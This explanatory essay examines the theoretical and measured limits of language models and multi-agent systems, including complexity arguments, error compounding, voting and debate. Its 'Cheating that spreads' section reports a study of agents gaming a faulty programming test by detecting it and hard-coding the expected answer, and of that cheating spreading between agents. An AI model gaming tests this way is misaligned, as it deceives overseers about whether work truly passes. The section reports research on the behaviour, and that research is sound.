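According to the theory, written steps should help most with long sequential problems. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on three small open models from 2024, with 7, 8 and 32 billion weights. The test compared the models' answers when they had to respond almost at once, usually within 32 tokens, with their answers when they could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

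| Test | Change in accuracy with written reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) | +54 to +68 |
| General knowledge and school science (MMLU and ARC-Challenge) | 0 to +5 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | −29, +9 and +23 |

The benefit of written reasoning also grew with the number of steps in a problem. On the simplest MATH problems, it raised the largest model's score from 46% to 88%. On the problems with the most equations, it raised the score from 15% to 83%. The gains on GSM8K, a set of word problems, stayed about as large when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers, so the models were not simply recalling answers.

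These results fit the theory but do not test the theorems. Chen and colleagues' lower bound, which inspired the study, applies only to impossibly long prompts. A complexity class describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so it does not strictly apply to a fixed set of school problems. Kurtulush acknowledges that the reasoning condition gave the models more computation as well as a place to write, and that the experiment cannot separate their effects. High scores on the knowledge tests left little room for improvement, and the models may have seen the questions in training.

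Kurtulush predicted that written reasoning might lower scores on the knowledge tests, but it did not. The only clear loss was on programming, where the 7-billion-weight model fell from 74% to 46%. Kurtulush has no explanation for this drop. The direct condition in the programming test allowed 256 tokens, enough to write a short function, so the test compared writing code immediately with explaining it first.

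### Information the prompt leaves out

More computation cannot supply facts that a model never received. Mguni, Ma and Wang proved a theorem to this effect in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (June 2026). They treat a prompt as a channel that carries a limited number of bits about what the user wants. If a family of tasks requires more bits than the channel carries, the model cannot tell some of the tasks apart, and its average error stays above a fixed minimum however much data or training it has.

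In their example, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale. True severity can be any number from 0 to 1, and the patient reports all values from 0.5 up to 0.6 as a 6. The model's best guess is the midpoint, 0.55. If all severities are equally likely, the typical error is about 3% of the full scale. However long the model reasons about the 6, it cannot tell whether the true value was 0.51 or 0.59.

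A human doctor who received only the number would face the same limit. The limit also shrinks quickly if the model can ask questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possible values and so cut the average squared error to a quarter, so three answers can cut it to 1/64. Prompts can also carry a lot of information, more than 16,000 bits in 1,000 tokens. The theorem shows that every finite channel is too small for some family of tasks, but not that the tasks people bring to a model belong to such a family. Many prompts fail simply because the user left something out.

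A second theorem in the paper concerns rules about what a model may output. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of needing urgent care, but a safety rule stops the model from outputting any probability above 60%. The model's answer will be wrong even if it computes the correct probability. Longer reasoning does not help here either, and only changing the rule would.

Mguni and colleagues suggest that external memory and observations such as images may loosen the first limit by giving the system more information about the task. They add that the model still has to compress what it receives into an internal representation of limited size. The gain can still be large. If a user reports only that "the login page is broken", a coding agent that can open the code, read the error log and try to log in can find out most of what the report leaves out without asking.

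## The paper that said AI agents cannot do complex tasks

A tool or a long chain of reasoning lets a system do far more than one forward pass can. Sikka and Sikka (2025) nevertheless argue in *Hallucination Stations*, a six-page paper from July, that language models and the agents built on them cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether another agent has done such a task correctly. They count the total operations in a pass, whereas the TC0 theorems concern how many must happen in sequence.

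### A fixed budget of operations

A transformer's attention step compares each token's list of numbers with those of the others. With N tokens and d numbers per list, this takes about N²·d operations. The number of operations depends on the prompt's length, not its content. Sikka and Sikka measured this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model used exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was a request to explain renewable energy or a riddle about square numbers.

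The argument is strongest for a model that has to answer immediately. Such a model performs the same number of operations on an easy question as on a hard one of the same length. If a task needs more operations than that, the model cannot carry it out, though it may still give the right answer from memory or by luck. The paper counts a lucky right answer as a hallucination too, because the model did not do the task.

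The measured figure is much larger than the formula suggests. Llama-3.2-3B has a width of 3,072, so N²·d for 17 tokens is less than 900,000. Nearly all the measured operations come from the model's 3.2 billion weights, each of which is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Two times 3.2 billion times 17 is about 109 billion. The formula understates the budget for a short prompt by a factor of more than 100,000, but the argument still holds because the budget is fixed.

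### The time hierarchy theorem

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a prompt of N tokens containing a task of size n, with n smaller than N. If the task has a complexity of "O(n³) or higher", a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". Strictly, O(n³) means that the number of steps grows no faster than n³, but the theorem requires a task that no method can do in fewer than on the order of n³ steps.

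The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It states that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in slightly more than n³ steps but not in n² steps.

The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. Let D be a program that reads the text of another program, n characters long, and runs that program on its own text for up to n³ steps. If the run produces an answer in time, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise, D answers "no". If the other program always finishes within n² steps, D has time to get its answer and reverse it, so their answers differ on that text. (If the text is so short that the overhead of running one program inside another matters, adding blank lines makes n large enough.) So no program that always finishes within n² steps can match D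 on every input, while D itself needs only slightly more than n³ steps.

Unlike the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, this theorem has been proved, but the hard problem it supplies is an artificial one about programs. It does not show that multiplying matrices or planning a delivery route takes n³ steps. Each of those claims would need its own proof, and such proofs are rare. The theorem applies to all programs that stop within n² steps, so it constrains a language model only if the model's total work stays within that limit.

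### One token or a whole answer

N²·d is the amount of computation in a single pass, which produces one token, so the model's total work isn't limited to that amount. A commenter called hwayne made this point on the programmers' forum Lobsters, in reply to yonkeltron's post about *Hallucination Stations*. hwayne wrote that a processor also does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle, but nobody concludes that it can't sort a list.

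For the Llama model, each further token adds about 6.4 billion operations, because the software keeps its results for earlier tokens. A 1,000-token answer adds more than six trillion operations, almost 60 times the measured figure for the prompt. The chain-of-thought theorems show that a model can simulate any program if it writes enough intermediate steps, has room for them and makes no mistakes. Theorem 1 could hold for a one-token answer, but it does not follow for longer answers.

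Sikka and Sikka considered this objection and wrote that reasoning models "intuitively" do not overcome the limit, but they left a rigorous analysis for later work. One of their reasons is that a single reasoning step may need more computation than one pass provides. But a model can split such a step into smaller ones, as it does when it simulates a Turing machine.

Their other reason is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks, and they cite a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at larger puzzles. Token limits do restrict what a model can work out in text. Claude Fable 5, which can output at most 128,000 tokens, could not write down each step of a calculation with 45 million multiplications, but it could write a program to do them.

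### Lists and matrices

The paper's first example is the task of listing every k-token string that can be made from a set of n tokens, much like the task Xu and colleagues gave to five models. For large k, the answer is too long for any model, person or conventional program to write.

Sikka and Sikka say that the same limit applies to counting such strings. That is a mistake, because the strings can be counted without listing them. With two tokens and a length of 100, there are 2^100 strings, a 31-digit number that takes eight multiplications to compute.

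The second example is multiplying two matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. In the school method, each entry of the product combines a row of one matrix with a column of the other, so two n×n matrices take n³ multiplications. The paper concludes that a model will fail if the dimensions exceed the size of its vocabulary. But vocabulary size does not affect the number of steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a square matrix that large would have more than ten billion entries.

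By the paper's own formula, a model has more than enough operations for this task. Two written-out n×n matrices have 2n² entries, and each entry takes at least one token, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. For two 100×100 matrices, N² is at least 400 million before multiplying by d, while the school method needs one million multiplications. The same applies to another of the paper's examples, the Floyd–Warshall method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, if the prompt includes a full table of distances.

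Matrices can also be multiplied in a number of steps that grows more slowly than n³. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose step count grows as about n^2.81, and mathematicians have since found methods with slower growth.

A model without tools may well get a large matrix product wrong, but the number of operations does not explain why. An agent with a code interpreter can do the task easily. At one token per entry, the largest square product Fable 5 could write in one reply is 357×357. Computing it takes about 45 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. An agent can also read the matrices from a file and save the product to another, so the numbers never enter the context window.

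### The shortest route

The paper's most interesting example is one agent checking another's work. Suppose the first agent proposes a route through 20 cities and the second has to verify that no shorter route exists. There are 19!/2 possible round trips, or about 6 × 10^16, so comparing them all at a billion per second would take about two years.

The example assumes that the second agent may not use bounds, heuristics or approximations, so it rules out the methods that people use for this problem. Even an exact method can be far faster than comparing every route. A standard one from the 1960s stores only the shortest path through each set of cities for each possible final city, then extends the stored paths one city at a time. For 20 cities this takes roughly 400 million steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

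For larger maps, solvers prove that a route is optimal by finding a lower bound on the length of every route. Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a square with sides of 1 km. Any round trip uses two roads at each town, and each road is at least 1 km long. Adding up the roads at all four towns gives at least 8 km, but this counts every road twice, so no round trip is shorter than 4 km. The trip around the square is exactly 4 km, which proves it is optimal without checking the alternatives.

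A bound like this is a certificate, extra information that makes a claim easy to check. Real solvers use more powerful bounds and divide a map into cases when one bound isn't enough. They have proved routes through tens of thousands of cities optimal. Most complexity theorists expect that some maps have no short certificate, so checking optimality can still take a very long time for any checker, whether a language model, a person or a conventional program.

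### When checking is easier than solving

Sikka and Sikka generalize from the route example. They argue that if a task takes at least n³ steps, checking the result will generally take at least n³ steps too, so one agent cannot verify another's work.

hwayne calls this a confusion between solving a problem and checking a solution. Many problems seem to take exponential time to solve although a proposed solution is quick to check. Finding a route shorter than 1,000 km may require a long search, but checking one only requires adding up its distances. This reply refutes the general claim. It doesn't dispose of the route example, because adding up the distances cannot show that a route is the shortest.

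Matrix multiplication, the paper's own example, is also easier to check than to do. To test whether C is the product of A and B, a program picks a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with the same list multiplied by C. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. For 1,000×1,000 matrices, one test takes three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the method taught in school. Twenty tests take 60 million multiplications and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times.

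The paper also points to software verification, where a program can have too many states to check one by one, as in the search for infinite loops. A programmer can sometimes avoid checking them all by finding a property that every step preserves. If a counter starts at zero and every step adds two, it can never be odd, however many states the program has. The hard part is finding a suitable property, which an agent can look for and pass to a conventional checker.

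### What the paper concedes

Theorem 1 covers any "LLM-based agent", but according to the paper's discussion, the limits concern individual models, and several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". The discussion also mentions combining models with more rigorous software as a way to reduce the problem. Most agents in practical use have tools and can call other models, so these concessions apply to them.

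The paper lists booking travel, filing taxes and making purchases among the uses of agents, but does not show that any of these tasks needs more than N²·d operations. It says tasks given to agents can exceed this limit, which is true of some tasks, and then warns against using language models for problems "of non-trivial complexity".

The paper drew little attention until January 2026, when the technology magazine Wired featured it. Landymore reported on the Wired article for the website Futurism, under the headline *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Vishal Sikka had told Wired that there is "no way [AI agents] can be reliable", and agreed that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. But Sikka also said that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Landymore includes this statement near the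 end of the article, but the headline has no such qualification.

According to Landymore, AI companies reply that safeguards outside the model can filter out its errors. This largely agrees with Sikka's statement about components. How well such safeguards work remains in dispute, and it can't be determined by counting operations.

### A proof by 10,000 agents

In September 2026, agents completed a task far beyond what the paper's conclusion suggests they could do. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force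 acts on it.

Sikka and Sikka also mention Navier–Stokes as an example of a computation that takes n³ steps or more. They mean fluid simulation, in which software divides a fluid into small cells and calculates their motion numerically. The agents' theorem is about the equations themselves, and proving it is a different task from running a simulation, so it doesn't refute the paper's statement about how many steps a simulation takes. It does count against the broader claim that agents cannot do complex work or verify it.

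About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof after about 88 hours, as Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (September 2026) also reports. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents had worked throughout, each would have written an average of 13 million tokens, or about 41 per second. The paper's budget for one pass is therefore a poor measure of the total.

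Human researchers at OpenAI directed the effort. They gave different versions of the question to different groups and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. They chose to focus on Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had earlier developed the technique of applying a smooth force. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, has questioned how OpenAI came to use an approach similar to his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute is about credit and does not affect the proof.

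### Why a checker matters

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and verifying it. Every step of a Lean proof must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small conventional program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the result.

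A Lean proof is a certificate, like the lower bound for a route. Finding it may take an enormous search, but the checker only has to go through the finished proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask, which is usually much easier than following the proof.

The checker also lets a system give a reliable result even if its agents are often wrong, because it rejects false proofs. A failed attempt only wastes time and money. One success doesn't show how often agents succeed, and OpenAI tried several famous problems in the same effort. Whether Sikka's doubts about reliability apply to a task depends mainly on whether the task has a good checker. Mathematics has one, and software has tests, which are partial checkers. No comparable checker can certify in advance every decision an agent might make while running a nuclear power plant.

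### The cost of long runs

Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a component with fixed abilities and prove how many calls, how much memory and how much checking a system needs to complete a task with it. This is a better way to measure what a task requires than a limit on computation per pass. Their theorems show that these requirements depend heavily on how the system manages its information.

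For example, suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each step needs only the previous result, and each result is 100 tokens long. A system that gives the model only the latest result sends it about 100,000 tokens in total. One that resends the whole history at every step sends about 50 million.

Storage can also replace repeated work. Zhao and colleagues analyze a task with two chains of n steps, in which the second chain needs the results of the first in a scrambled order. A system with too little room to store those results has to compute them repeatedly. If the context window holds C results and external memory holds S, the number of model calls grows in proportion to n²/(C+S) + n. For chains of 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 100,000 calls if the two together hold ten results and 2,000 if they hold a thousand.

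They also show that checks can reduce the number of calls. In one family of tasks, a mistake leaves no later sign, so the system has to repeat each step several times to be confident in it, and longer tasks need more repetitions per step. With a perfect check after every step, the repetitions per step no longer grow with the length of the task, although the check itself takes computation.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of mathematics problems and found that it could often combine many steps in a single call. This used much less input than working step by step, but the answers were less reliable.

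## The argument that errors multiply over long tasks

A system with enough time, memory and tools for a long task can still fail because of one mistake along the way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues from this that language models of the current type are "doomed". Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε and every step has to be right. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

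(1 − ε)^n.

A model with an error rate of one in a thousand per step (ε = 0.001) completes 1,000 steps without a mistake 36.8% of the time. It completes 10,000 steps without a mistake 0.0045% of the time, or about once in 22,000 attempts.

LeCun applies the formula to tokens. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces a post in which he wrote that training can make ε smaller but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". But a model can be useful without eliminating it. By the same formula, a model succeeds at least half the time if ε is below about 0.69/n, which for a 10,000-step task is about one error per 14,400 steps. With a tenfold lower error rate, the model can complete tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

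### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra and asks whether its assumptions hold for real systems. LeCun states one of these assumptions explicitly. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes a slide that gives the formula "assuming independence of errors", and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

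Independence means that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. If errors come in bursts instead, more attempts have no errors. With an average of one error per thousand steps, about 90% of 1,000-step attempts would be error-free if errors came in bursts of ten, compared with 37% if they were independent.

The formula also assumes a constant error rate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) focuses on errors at a few key tokens. If only 50 tokens in an answer of 1,000 can ruin it, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the answer is right 95% of the time. The error rate can also rise during a task as the context window fills with earlier work.

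The argument depends most on the assumption that the model never recovers from a mistake. If, at each step, a model makes a mistake with probability 0.001 and repairs an outstanding mistake with probability 0.1, then in the long run its work contains an unrepaired mistake only about 1% of the time (0.001/0.101), whether the task has 10,000 steps or a million. Similarly, the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could abandon their false starts.

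Some versions of the argument also assume a single right path, so any departure from it counts as an error. LeCun's version allows for many correct answers, since ε is the chance that a token leaves the "tree" of them. But few tokens leave the tree permanently. After writing a wrong number, a model can usually write a correction.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which described an experiment that seemed to show the collapse directly. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. In the other puzzles, the solver swaps two colors of checkers along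 a row, rearranges stacks of blocks, or ferries actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens and had no tools. For some tests the researchers added OpenAI's o3-mini. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

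The reasoning models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In the checkers puzzle it began at 24 moves, and in the river crossing at only 11. Near the collapse, the models wrote less reasoning even though they had tokens left. Giving them a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made no meaningful difference.

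Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Others took the results as evidence of a limit in principle. Sikka and Sikka cited them to support their claim about agents. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) wrote that the results made clear that the reliability of leading models "is fundamentally limited".

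The results don't fit the formula with a single error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake in the ten-disk puzzle at around move 100, which suggests an error rate near 1% per move. At that rate it should have solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about 73% of the time, but it solved it nearly every time. With 12 disks it failed before move 50, and in the river crossing it made only about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles in training.

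### Replies to the Apple study

Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests confused reasoning with "typing", because a model had to write out every move. If each move takes ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. The prompt also asked for complete lists of moves during the reasoning, so even 12 disks might not fit.

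Lawsen also objects that some puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across, but the original study counted the models' answers as failures.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, and pointed out that the models had already failed at much smaller sizes. With eight disks, the first mistake came around move 40 of 255. To test whether the random choice of tokens caused the failures, they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely token. The model collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with random choice.

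These answers deal with both objections at the sizes where the collapse began, so the experiment did find a real weakness in early-2025 models at long, mechanical work, but it cannot show that the weakness is permanent. The researchers excluded tools to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself. That is reasonable for their question, but the result doesn't apply to a system that can run code, since a program of a few lines solves the Tower of Hanoi.

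### A million moves without an error

Five months later, Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and gave it no tools. In each call, the model received the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position, which became the input to the next call.

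For every move, the system kept collecting answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. The odds of choosing the right answer are easy to calculate if each vote is independently right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Each sequence of votes that the right answer wins has k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and the original is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely. The odds in favor of the right answer are therefore (p/(1−p))^k to 1.

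With ε = 0.01, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises them to 99³, or 970,299 to 1.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong result at one step | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | about 10^−4,577 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | less than 10^−46 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

Reaching a lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average, because the model is usually right. Each extra vote in the required lead allows a task about 99 times longer at the same overall risk. GPT-4.1 mini made on the order of one mistake per thousand steps, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three. The experiment is consistent with (1 − ε)^n, but it shows that a system can make ε far smaller than the model's own error rate.

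The researchers supplied much of the solution. They divided the task into single moves and put the strategy in each prompt. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move with another disk. Ordinary software passed the position from one step to the next, counted the votes and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which were more often wrong.

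Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution, not insight. The method would not work on a task that nobody knew how to split into steps, or where the most common answer at some step was wrong. In a smaller test, they had the model choose by vote how to split up multiplication problems. It solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

Shojaee and colleagues had also supplied the algorithm in one test, without success, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the difference. The new system also gave each call a short, fresh context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this choice as a trade-off between the errors a long context causes and the information lost when one agent hands over to another. In their illustrative example, an agent checks transactions in a ledger, and its error rate rises from about 1% on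 the first to 19% on the 100th. A single agent would check all 100 correctly about once in 50,000 attempts. A chain of agents that each check one transaction would succeed about 5% of the time, even though each handover lowers the chance of success by 2%. For fewer than 22 transactions, the single agent does better.

Anchan and Sen also measured both costs for one real model on a ledger task. They predicted that a group of agents working five steps each would overtake a single agent once the task reached ten steps. The group did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps).

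### When voters make the same mistake

Voting worked on the Tower of Hanoi because most errors were random slips. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But one of the million steps needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers they published for that step, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. If most samples had contained that mistake, more votes would have made the wrong result more certain.

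*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the share of right votes is

p(1−p)(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N.

If 1,000 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the share of right votes has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so the majority is almost always right. With a correlation of 0.2 between votes, the standard deviation is about 22 points, and adding voters hardly reduces it. The share of right votes can then easily fall below half.

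Even the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how well a group can do. Compare two pools of three models, each answering four questions:

| | Models that are wrong, pool 1 | Models that are wrong, pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C | none |
| Question 2 | A | A and B |
| Question 3 | B | A and C |
| Question 4 | C | B and C |

In both pools, every model misses two questions and every pair of models misses exactly one question together. A majority vote gets three questions right in pool 1 but only one in pool 2. A perfect selector, which always picks a right answer if any model gives one, gets three right in pool 1 and all four in pool 2.

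*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses β for the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. Neither a vote nor a program that picks one model's answer can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems. Every model got the same 17 wrong out of the 330 that all of them attempted, so the ceiling was 94.8%. Most groups score below their ceiling because there is no way to know which model to trust.

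*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how large that gap can be. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

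### Does discussion help?

Letting agents debate, rather than only vote, does not necessarily make them better at correcting shared mistakes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, in a simple model of debate, discussion does not make an agent more likely to be right on average. Each agent keeps a tally of support for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of the tally. It then adds the other agents' answers to its own tally. If the right answer has 60% of the support in every agent's tally, each new answer is right with probability 60%, so the expected share stays at 60%.

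In experiments with five copies of a small Qwen model, a single agent averaged 72.1% over seven tests, the best form of debate averaged 73.8%, and a plain majority vote averaged 76.9%. The ranking was the same with a small Llama model.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, under which debate can beat voting if at least one response points strongly to the truth. The theorems differ on whether agents can recognize a good answer. Such recognition is plausible for a proof or a program they can test, and less so for a fact none of them knows.

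Another argument against groups of agents, from Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), is that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the text its sender read. A single agent with all the text could write the same message to itself and act on it, so in theory it does at least as well. The proof assumes that one agent can use its whole context perfectly, which the ledger experiment contradicts. The proof also doesn't cover agents that look up new information.

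In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) quantify the difference between gathering information and reasoning. In one of their models, a coordinator must find the one time slot that two service providers share. If the reports it receives leave h equally likely slots and it can check q of them, its chance of naming the right slot is at most (q+1)/h. With ten possible slots, the limit is 30% for two checks and 40% for three, however long the coordinator reasons.

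Agents can also save time by working in parallel. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, studied groups of hard-attention transformers in which each agent holds part of the input. They proved that a group cannot reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, because one agent could do all the agents' work in turn. But if 1,000 agents share a million swaps of five objects, each can work through 1,000 swaps at the same time, and ten rounds of combining their results in pairs complete the job. Ignoring constant factors, that takes about 1,010 steps instead of a million.

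Chains of lookups allow no such gain in the worst case. To find the boss of George's friend, the agent that knows everyone's boss has to wait for the agent that knows everyone's friends. If agents voted without communicating and each could write only a short chain of thought, deciding whether a long string has an even number of 1s would take a superpolynomial number of them, while agents that combine partial results need at most one per symbol.

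### Cheating that spreads

Communication can also spread errors. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. For instance, it could write code that detected the test and returned the expected answer.

In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Over five rounds, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated in every round by design. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

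Experiments in smaller teams give stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because Vaid could change one detail at a time. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat shown as accepted in a record of the team's work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still showed agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats went on to cheat.

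Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and in the large networks no agent cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Even so, the results show why a designer cannot estimate a group's reliability by testing one agent and assuming the others fail independently.

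### Half-lives for agents

Evidence on longer, more realistic tasks comes from METR, an organization that tests AI agents. It orders tasks by how long they take a person and reports each agent's 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and for a task of length t it is

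2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the (1 − ε)^n argument with time in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would succeed on a quarter of 20-hour tasks. It would reach 80% on tasks of about three hours, and 99% only on tasks under nine minutes.

Ord has since changed position. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's view that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the risk declines as a task goes on. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts from their 50% horizon.

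Zhao proves that METR's curves cannot settle this. Suppose half of the tasks at every length have a half-life of one hour, and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The overall success rate falls by 22% between one-hour and two-hour tasks, but by only 7% between ten-hour and 11-hour tasks. The hourly risk of failure seems to decline, although it is constant within every task, because the long tasks that an agent completes are more likely to be of the easier kind.

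Zhao then tested two open models by giving them the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. This is evidence against a constant error rate, and in these tests the rise in errors made longer tasks harder than the formula predicts.

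METR's repeated runs also show that failures are not independent. According to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of runs. If the runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore likely to fail it again, and rerunning the agent helps less than the formula implies.

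## The limit on search with one vector per document

A system that lacks a fact can look it up, but the search may not return the right documents. One common search method stores a single list of numbers for each document. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue that this design restricts which documents a search can ever return together.

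The search uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. That length, called the vector's dimension, is usually between several hundred and 4,096. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a search about heart attacks can return a page that uses only the term "myocardial infarction".

The system computes a vector for every document in advance, which makes search fast because it never has to reread the documents. For each query, it computes a vector and scores every document by the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It then returns the k documents with the highest scores. Because the query affects the result only through its vector, no query can retrieve a given set of k documents unless some vector gives those documents the highest scores.

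### Four documents on a circle

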